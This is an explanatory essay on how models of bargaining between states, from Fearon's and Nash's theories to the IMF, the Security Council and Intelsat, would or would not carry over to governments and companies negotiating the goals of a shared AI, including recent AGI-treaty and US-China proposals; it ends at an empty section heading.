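# Where Bargaining Between States Fails as a Model for Governing a Shared AI's Goals

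## How states bargain, and what bargaining over an AI's goals would mean

A shared AI is one AI system, or one family of systems, whose goals several parties set jointly. The AI should act on behalf of all these parties, called its principals, which might be governments, companies or both. The principals have to agree on the AI's objective, which is what its makers build it to pursue. They could write it as a formula, a set of rules or a document for use in training. Under several proposals, rival powers would negotiate the objective, much as states negotiate treaties and voting shares, instead of racing to build separate AIs on their own terms.

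Bargaining between states is an appealing model for governing a shared AI's goals. States with opposed interests and no government above them have struck deals for centuries, and political scientists and economists have a fairly exact theory of when such deals are possible, who gets how much and why they sometimes collapse. But the theory makes assumptions about the parties and what they divide, and an AI's goals may not fit those assumptions.

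### The deals that beat fighting

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a prize of size 1, such as disputed territory. A deal gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If the two fight, A takes everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A a and B b, measured relative to the value of the prize. Two states that see little to gain from beating each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if the war would do little damage. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so A prefers a deal to war when x is more than p − a, and B prefers it when x is less than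 p + b. The bargaining range is the set of deals between those limits, which both states prefer to war.

Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, which is 0.2 less in total than the whole prize. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than war. The range of such splits is always as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a peaceful deal.

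Fearon needs only three assumptions for this. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if no deal is made, here 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal requires everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. The disagreement point need not be a war. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff, and if they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join.

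### Which deal the parties reach

The parties still have to choose one deal from the range. The best-known method comes from the mathematician John Nash, who imagined in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) two bargainers who are fully rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set four conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other available deal should be better for both. If the situation looks the same from either side, both should gain the same. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome, and neither should changing the units in which anyone measures satisfaction. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal.

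In the example, A gains x − 0.5 and B gains 0.7 − x. The product of these gains is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075, at x = 0.55, and it is the same at x = 0.65. It peaks at 0.01 when x is 0.6, so the Nash solution gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Adding the gains would not identify a single best split, because every split in the range yields the same total gain of 0.2.

The result can also depend on the parties' bargaining power and attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version for parties of unequal power, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its power. If A held three quarters of the bargaining power, A's share would rise to 0.65. In the tariff example, the two sides settle on a rate of one half when neither minds risk. If the candidate country becomes more cautious, they settle on one third, which suits the European Union better.

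### Threat advantage

The plain Nash rule treats A and B alike, and each gains 0.1 from the deal. A still ends up with 50% more than B, entirely because of the disagreement point, since A could expect 0.5 from a war and B only 0.3. A has a threat advantage, which means it gets a larger share because it would fare better, or could do more harm, without a deal.

A higher chance of winning a war is only one source of this advantage. If A's chance of victory stays at 0.6 but war costs A 0.05 and B 0.15, the bargaining range runs from 0.55 to 0.75 and the Nash solution moves to 0.65. A is no more likely to win and has contributed nothing to the prize, but it can now hurt B more and suffer less itself. Nash's 1950 paper covers only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the treatment to threats.

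The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. He argues that people accept principles of justice to avoid resorting to force and cunning, so those principles cannot rank claims by the parties' ability to intimidate and coerce.

Rawls illustrates the point with a case from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which two neighbours, Matthew the trumpeter and Luke the pianist, must divide the evenings for playing. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite allots him twenty-six evenings to Luke's seventeen. Rawls thinks that something has clearly gone wrong, and that the bargaining lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

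Bargaining theorists can reasonably reply that an equal split would give A 0.5, exactly what it expects from war, so A would have no reason to sign. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, an equal split would fall outside the bargaining range. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read as describing what negotiators will do or as recommending what they should do, and Rawls's objection applies only to the second reading. An unjust deal may still be the only kind available. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, tries to reconcile the two readings by having the parties first choose disagreement points as rights, which equalises their bargaining power, and only then divide the surplus. Between states, however, there is nobody to uphold those rights if the stronger party ignores them.

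Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not tariffs or borders. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls adds that historical advantages and accidents of the past should not affect an agreement on principles that will regulate those institutions into the future. Agreeing on the objective of a powerful and long-lived AI seems more like agreeing on such principles than like negotiating a tariff.

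### Why bargains fail

If deals that beat war always exist, something has to explain why states miss them. Fearon finds three coherent explanations.

One reason bargaining fails is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks its own is 0.5. If A will not take less than 0.7 of the prize and B will not take less than 0.4, their demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can gain by bluffing or keeping quiet. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate picture of its own army, but it could not use that knowledge to win concessions. Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements,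 and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does, with costs still at 0.1 each. A will hold its fire only if it gets more than 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets less than 0.55. Deals that both prefer to war still exist, but none of them is a self-enforcing agreement, one that holds without an outside enforcer because each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have often caused wars by themselves. He does not find leaders reasoning that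 way even in July 1914, and thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals that would hold and make other bargaining problems worse. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

The remaining explanation is that some issues, such as which prince sits on a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this less compelling because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain, and Powell argues that it is really a commitment problem.

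According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and whether war breaks out in a given case is close to random. Similarly, finding private information or a commitment problem in a negotiation over an AI shows how the talks could fail but isn't enough to predict that they will.

### How institutions turn strength into votes

States that expect to bargain repeatedly often build a standing institution for it. In a power-weighted institution, the stronger members hold more votes or a veto.

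The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members with one vote each. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen vote in favour. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. The United Nations, in *Voting System*, attributes the veto to the five countries' key roles in founding the organisation and the important part its founders expected them to keep playing in international security. According to an account from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, the veto secures the cooperation of the states that hold it, and extra votes go to states that might otherwise not respect the agreement, while states that would comply anyway get nothing extra. This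 is another case of threat advantage, but here it brings a state votes instead of territory.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis, weights its votes instead. Every member gets the same number of "basic votes", plus more votes based on its quota, a financial commitment that broadly reflects its place in the world economy. Most everyday decisions need half the votes, and major ones need 85%. The United States holds 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), so it can block any major decision alone.

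Weighted votes need updating as economies grow, so the IMF's governors review its quotas at least every five years. According to *IMF Quotas* (IMF, 2023), any change needs 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent. The United States can therefore block a revision that would end its veto. Researchers at Boston University call redistributing all quotas strictly by the IMF's current formula a non-starter. They calculated that it would lower the American share to 13.99%, which would end the veto, and raise China's from 6.08% to 13.84%.

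Members' shares of the votes lag well behind changes in the size of their economies. Changes that the members agreed in 2010 did not take effect until 2016. The next review ended in 2020 with no increase in quotas. The one after that ended in December 2023 with a 50% increase, but the package cannot take effect without the American part, which the US Congress had still not authorised two years later. Meanwhile, China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China's frustration over votes helped prompt it to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes.

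These bodies also serve weaker members. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes two protections that help weak states get better terms by saying no. Blocking rights let them hold up decisions and ask for concessions, and exit clauses make a threat to leave more credible.

### What the parties to a shared AI would settle

When states bargain over a shared AI, the AI's objective takes the place of the territory. Two governments, A and B, consider building one AI to run a large joint research programme. The disagreement point is what each would get without the joint project. That might be a contest between two separate AIs, in which case A's chance of winning the contest takes the place of its chance of winning a war. The bargain has at least four parts: weights, rules, forbidden actions and a procedure for change.

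A weight is how much one principal's wishes count in the AI's objective. It resembles a voting share or a slice of territory but can work very differently. Suppose the AI divides a budget to maximise 0.6 times A's satisfaction plus 0.4 times B's. If each unit of money adds the same satisfaction for either side, A gets the entire budget, because A's satisfaction counts for more. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the money, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the split is 60 to 40. The same weights can therefore leave B with two fifths of the budget or none of it, so B would want to know which outcome to expect before agreeing to them.

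A weighted sum also requires a common unit. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, doubling the European Union's satisfaction scores leaves the Nash solution at a tariff rate of one half. The simple sum of the two sides' scores is the same at every tariff before the doubling, but highest at a tariff of zero after it. Principals who had agreed on their weights would still have to agree on how to measure what each wants, and each would gain by overstating its own wants.

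It is also unclear what should set the voting weights. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that weighted voting suited the early international commodity organisations because they had narrow functions and could easily base the weights on exports and imports. A general-purpose AI has a much broader function. Money, computing power, population and technical skill would each produce different weights, and each principal would probably favour the measure that gave it the most weight.

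Rules would cover whose instruction the AI follows when two conflict, what it must disclose to both principals, and whether it may act on one principal's territory without permission. A weighted sum handles these matters badly. Prohibitions would rule out some actions whatever the weights, such as helping one principal attack the other. A prohibition can block an action, as a veto does, but a principal has to foresee the action in order to bargain for the prohibition, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can read a draft resolution before vetoing it.

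The procedure for changing the AI's goals would specify who may propose an amendment, how often, and how large a majority it needs, as the IMF's articles and reviews do for quotas. It would also have to specify who carries the amendment out, because states can put an amended treaty into effect by changing their own behavior, but an amended objective has no effect until someone retrains or replaces the AI.

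### What the interstate model takes for granted

Some conditions for bargaining between states are explicit in Fearon's model. Others are part of the institutions and are so ordinary between states that they rarely need stating.

The parties are lasting states. Fearon treats each one as a single decision-maker and sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer for it. Governments fall, but the state usually keeps its role in international negotiations. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's veto, and the People's Republic took over China's seat at the IMF in 1980. A party that expects to be bargaining decades from now has more to lose by breaking its word.

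States have no authority above them that can police their agreements, a condition Fearon calls anarchy. A deal between states therefore has to be self-enforcing to last.

States can reopen a deal, so early mistakes, though harmful, are seldom permanent. The IMF reviews its quotas on a schedule, members of many organisations can leave, and a state that finds a settlement intolerable can, at worst, go back to fighting.

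Power shifts slowly between states, and the basic model treats state A's chance of winning as fixed. China's share of world output took more than two decades to grow fivefold, and the IMF's allocation of votes has still fallen far behind.

Receiving the prize does not change what the parties want. A and B know how much they value each share before they bargain, and they value it the same way after they receive it. Fearon explicitly assumes that motivations never change in his cases of commitment problems. Unlike territory, an AI might advise its new owner about what to want.

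Finally, the parties can observe compliance. Fearon's states may hide their strength and resolve, but they can see who holds the territory and whether an army has crossed the border. Verifying that another party is keeping an agreement is harder when the agreement covers weapons in storage. For an AI's objective, the principals would have to check what a trained system is actually pursuing, which they cannot learn from the text they signed.

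## Proposals that apply interstate models to a shared AI

Governments can agree to limit AI, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. They can also agree on the goals of an AI they hold jointly. A government can keep a promise about limits by holding back, and it still chooses its own AI's goals. To agree on shared goals, governments have to build or adopt a system together and decide what it should do when they want different things.

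Most precedents set limits, as arms-control treaties do when they cap the number of weapons or keep them from spreading. Weapons have no goals, so states don't have to negotiate them. Joint ventures are a closer match because the parties own something together. One of the most detailed proposals for a shared AI is modelled on Intelsat, a satellite joint venture from the 1960s.

### Intelsat

Intelsat owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the system alone but wanted partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. European governments considered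 threatening to set up a rival but realised they lacked the technology.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on the satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, which added calls between the American mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%.

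It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

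In return for these terms, the Americans promised to negotiate again. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans looked forward to bargaining from a stronger position, and the Americans tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management role by 1979. They also set up a procedure for approving regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out.

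The definitive agreements consisted of a main treaty between states and a second agreement whose signatories put up the capital. A state could sign the second agreement itself or name a telecommunications body to sign it, as the United States did with COMSAT. Each signatory's share of the investment followed its share of the traffic. Every state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, while seats on the board that managed the system depended on investment shares.

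Intelsat then lost ground to domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War removed much of the American political motive, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

Its members came closest to choosing an objective when they chose an orbit. AT&T's medium-altitude satellites were closer to ready but needed expensive ground stations. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, worked with cheaper stations and so suited poorer countries. The United States pushed successfully for the geostationary design while its influence was greatest. That choice settled whom the system would serve, but the satellites relayed whatever users sent, so the owners never had to decide what a satellite should do when two owners wanted opposite things.

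### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose early Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the most capable people at almost any economically valuable mental work. They argue that Intelsat shows a joint project is possible, and that weighted voting could leave the United States in primary control while giving its allies real influence. They do not argue that a joint project is desirable.

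They also say where the comparison is weak. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which would make the United States less willing to share it. But the United States needs its allies more than it did then, because nobody can currently replace the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC or the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That gives the allies a threat advantage that the Europeans of 1964 lacked. The Americans agreed to a smaller share later because they expected their lead to shrink, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States might refuse such a trade if it expected its lead in AGI to grow.

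The paper's closing list of open questions covers membership, voting shares, the sharing of benefits, enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology, but not what goals the AGI would pursue.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought says the details are almost certainly wrong, but offers them to give critics something concrete to respond to. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

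Votes would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale to other governments and to companies, though companies would not get votes. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model relies much more on private shareholding.) The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development.

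Members of the joint project would agree not to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved and supervised the training. Countries outside the project that also refrained from such training would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The project therefore depends on an agreement about limits, and it puts pressure on outsiders by worsening their disagreement point.

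The draft covers goals in more detail than the 2025 paper. Its "beneficial" AGI would improve people's reasoning and cooperation, protect individual rights and help people live longer and happier lives. Members would also vote on constraints for the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The draft's one example of a constraint is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

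The treaty draft supplies two of the four parts of a bargain over an AI's objective, a procedure for change and one prohibition. It doesn't settle how much each member's wishes count or what the AI does when two members give it conflicting instructions. The voting shares don't settle these questions either, because a share of the votes is not a weight in the objective. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide some questions entirely and others not at all, whereas a weight of 0.52 would make American wishes count for slightly more than everyone else's combined in each of the AI's choices. A country with 1% of the votes might lose every ballot and still end up with an AI that treats its citizens as well as anyone else's, if the majority had written impartiality into the document.

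The voting rule for the model spec therefore matters a great deal, and the note gives two versions of it. In the main proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The treaty text requires only the two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. Under the treaty text, it could then set the AI's goals alone. Under the main proposal, it would also need the consent of at least five of the other eight founding members.

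The draft follows Intelsat in making the treaty interim, with a definitive one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought wants to avoid lock-in, meaning a situation that is practically impossible to reverse for a very long time, although this comes last in its rough ranking of the project's aims. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill likewise proposes that new institutions of this kind should lapse unless their members reauthorise them. Such a clause reopens negotiation over voting shares on a fixed date, but does not by itself retrain an AI already in use.

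### One lab, two models

The Intelsat proposals start with American allies, while Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, start with the two main rivals. They argue that an AI race is dangerous even before anyone wins it, since a country that falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can. They also argue that disarmament would sacrifice too much. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the science, medicine and wealth that would have come from it.

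Their alternative relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and neither could dominate. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one and giving the merged lab enough money, talent and computing power to stay ahead of every other lab. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

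The lab would train one base model and then make two versions of it, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The two governments would share the capabilities, which are the expensive part, and each would set its own version's objective. This nearly avoids the question of goals. It makes the AI divisible again, like territory, and interstate bargaining handles divisible goods best.

Neither version would act for both countries, and two powerful AIs with different goals would face each other. Goldstein and Salib accept this drawback because they want a balance of power. The lab would still have to choose, for both countries, which dangerous abilities to leave out of the base model and which safeguards neither country could remove. The two governments might well disagree about both choices.

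The proposal also leaves part of the credibility problem unsolved. A government that could hide a better model could also hide a second lab, and it would be more tempted to do so once its researchers had learned everything they could at the joint lab. The equal split of computing power looks less likely than it did in 2025. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

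### One "consensus" superintelligence

The suggestion that deals most directly with a shared AI's goals is an internet forum comment on Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper about dividing resources.

In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all the others. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same to a country as the last. On that scale, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000, whereas an even split would give each country 5,000. Both would prefer the split as long as each one's chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%.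 The bargaining range exists here because both countries dislike risk, rather than because war is costly, as in Fearon's model, and the gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win. Forethought concludes that such a deal would have to come early and admits that it would be hard to enforce.

Each country would still use its half as it liked. OscarD, a commenter on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), worried that this could lead to threats, war or wasteful competition between the two halves. OscarD suggested that the United States and China should jointly build one "consensus" superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and align it to "the good".

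OscarD described two versions. In the first, each country would get some influence in the AI's "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for different moral views bargain over what the AI should do. This is an ordinary bargain over how much weight each country gets. In the second, which OscarD preferred, the governments would agree on some core moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection. They would train the AI on plenty of Western and Chinese texts and let it act as it saw fit. Presumably each government believes its own system is right, so each should expect the AI to come to agree with it.

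Suppose each of two governments is 80% sure that the joint AI will settle on that government's goals. Each then values the joint AI at 0.8 of the future and an even race at only 0.5, so both sign the agreement. Their estimates can't both be right, because they add up to 1.6, and at least one government will be disappointed. In Fearon's account of war, the same sort of mutual overconfidence makes bargaining fail, but here it helps the governments agree and delays the disappointment until the AI has settled on its goals.

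The proposal's weak point is that it assumes the governments hold their official beliefs firmly enough to bet on them. A ruling party may want to stay in power whether or not impartial reflection would endorse its rule. Even sincere believers would fight over the reading list, since the choice of texts could sway the result, so they would end up negotiating over training data instead of weights. OscarD conceded that the idea was far outside what politicians would currently consider, but thought it was not much less feasible than dividing the future's resources.

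Another commenter, MichaelDickens, replied that two powers willing to cooperate on superintelligence should first agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement. MichaelDickens would welcome a later global agreement on what the AI should do, but thinks current work should aim for the agreement to delay building it.

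This order seems better, because an agreement on goals is of little use while nobody can reliably make a superintelligence pursue the goals it has been given. A pause that held both countries back would also weaken Forethought's reason for haste, because neither would be pulling ahead and the uncertainty that makes sharing attractive would last. But if one country secretly advanced during the pause, the other would lose both its lead and its best chance of a deal.

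### The dispute over precedents

The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a model for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against this on three grounds. First, AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly as a weapon. Second, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that a few countries can withhold from the rest. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, competitors may eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Third, AI becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

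The commentary recommends working through standards bodies and sector regulators instead, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Its argument about chips also weakens the case for Intelsat for AGI, whose monopoly would fail if outsiders could train equally powerful systems without the members' chips. Making the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea founding members helps with the hardware but not with better algorithms. The third argument weakens these proposals less, because the commentary accepts that superintelligence might give its first builder a lasting advantage, which is the situation the proposals for shared projects are meant to address.

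Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* responds to the Intelsat paper and objects more to the timing of such proposals than to the choice of precedent. Leicht argues that governments will almost never build meaningful international institutions for AI before a crisis. The United States wants little from other countries on AI and no longer makes concessions to allies in order to lead them, as it did in the 1960s. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and each will change its mind several times before a treaty is ready. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about products and nearly collapsed when AI became a major political issue partway through.

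Leicht expects narrow agreements that follow a shock. The victorious naval powers of the First World War continued a costly arms race until 1922, stopping only once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed one danger from one country. Leicht doesn't claim that such bargains are good, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning about what leaders agree to under political pressure. Leicht advises preparing short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting.

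Forethought partly agrees. It justifies its treaty draft as preparation for an event that suddenly changes political opinion. Diplomacy is also not always too slow, since Intelsat's interim agreements came only two years after the American law that began the process. But the Americans had committed to an international system before they consulted anyone, and no government has made a similar commitment on AI.

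Leicht's approach works better for setting limits on AI than for choosing its goals. Leaders in a hurry can ban a particular use of AI or agree to report accidents, even after the systems exist. An objective for a shared AI has to cover disputes that nobody has had yet, and developers need it while they are training the system. If governments wait for a crisis, they will probably be negotiating over AIs whose goals someone else has already chosen.

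### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials held the first dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

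At their summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders made the dialogue a standing one and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts might make relations more stable.

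Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. In their own remarks, however, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

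The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

All of these are limits or ways of exchanging information. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, likewise finds common ground in shared dangers and in a rough consensus on how much computing power makes a system worth closer scrutiny. None of the announced results concerns an AI that the two countries would own together or the goals it should pursue. Bessent kept even the military understanding separate from the race, insisting that American labs must keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due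 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

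## When the parties are companies and individuals

Governments held all of those talks, but companies choose the goals of the AIs now in use. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, both public, describe how the companies' models should behave, and the companies use them in training. In both documents, the developer has already decided whose instruction prevails when two conflict, which the principals of a shared AI would have to negotiate. Broadly, the developer's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of businesses that build on the model and then the requests of individual users.

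Governments and users have no vote on these documents. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, members of the United Nations committed to keeping their digital technology laws in line with human rights law. They only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights, because companies were not parties to the agreement.

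A negotiation over a shared AI's goals might have to include companies, their owners and employees, and the people affected by the results.

### Who controls a developer

It can be hard to tell who would speak for a company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got a claim on profits but very little control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. The ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same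 proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three, according to the prospectus figures in Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees choose their own successors. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, through shares that carry no general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

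Seven founders and four trustees therefore have most of the control over the company that writes the constitution for Claude, its AI model. If a government reached an agreement with the founders about Claude's goals, directors chosen by the trust might refuse to carry it out, and a few departures could end the founders' voting power. The government would want to know who could bind the company and for how long.

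### What a state has that a company lacks

A state controls territory, so it can host data centres or close them, while a company's data centres always stand in some country that can tax, search or seize them. States also tend to outlast their governments, whereas investors can buy a company, its board can split it and a court can dissolve it. Other governments recognise even a bad government's claim to speak and sign for its population, but a company has no such claim, even if a billion people use its products.

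The most important difference in bargaining is that a state has a threat of its own. In Fearon's model, each side's share depends on what it could win by fighting, but a company's options without a deal depend on what its state allows. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the powers that the US government already uses over private arms manufacturers. The government can make them put its orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices, place its own staff in their factories, and limit foreign ownership.

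A few companies have had armies. The British East India Company ruled much of India and had some 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. But Parliament had been regulating it since 1773, and after the rebellion of 1857 it transferred the company's territory and troops to the Crown.

Governments don't always use their powers. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on some advanced AI models as well as on chips. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on theories of international political economy to explain such choices. Governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, because the companies add to national power abroad. A company may therefore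 have a lot of freedom in practice, but it can't be sure of keeping it once its AI becomes important enough.

### Why the number of bargainers matters

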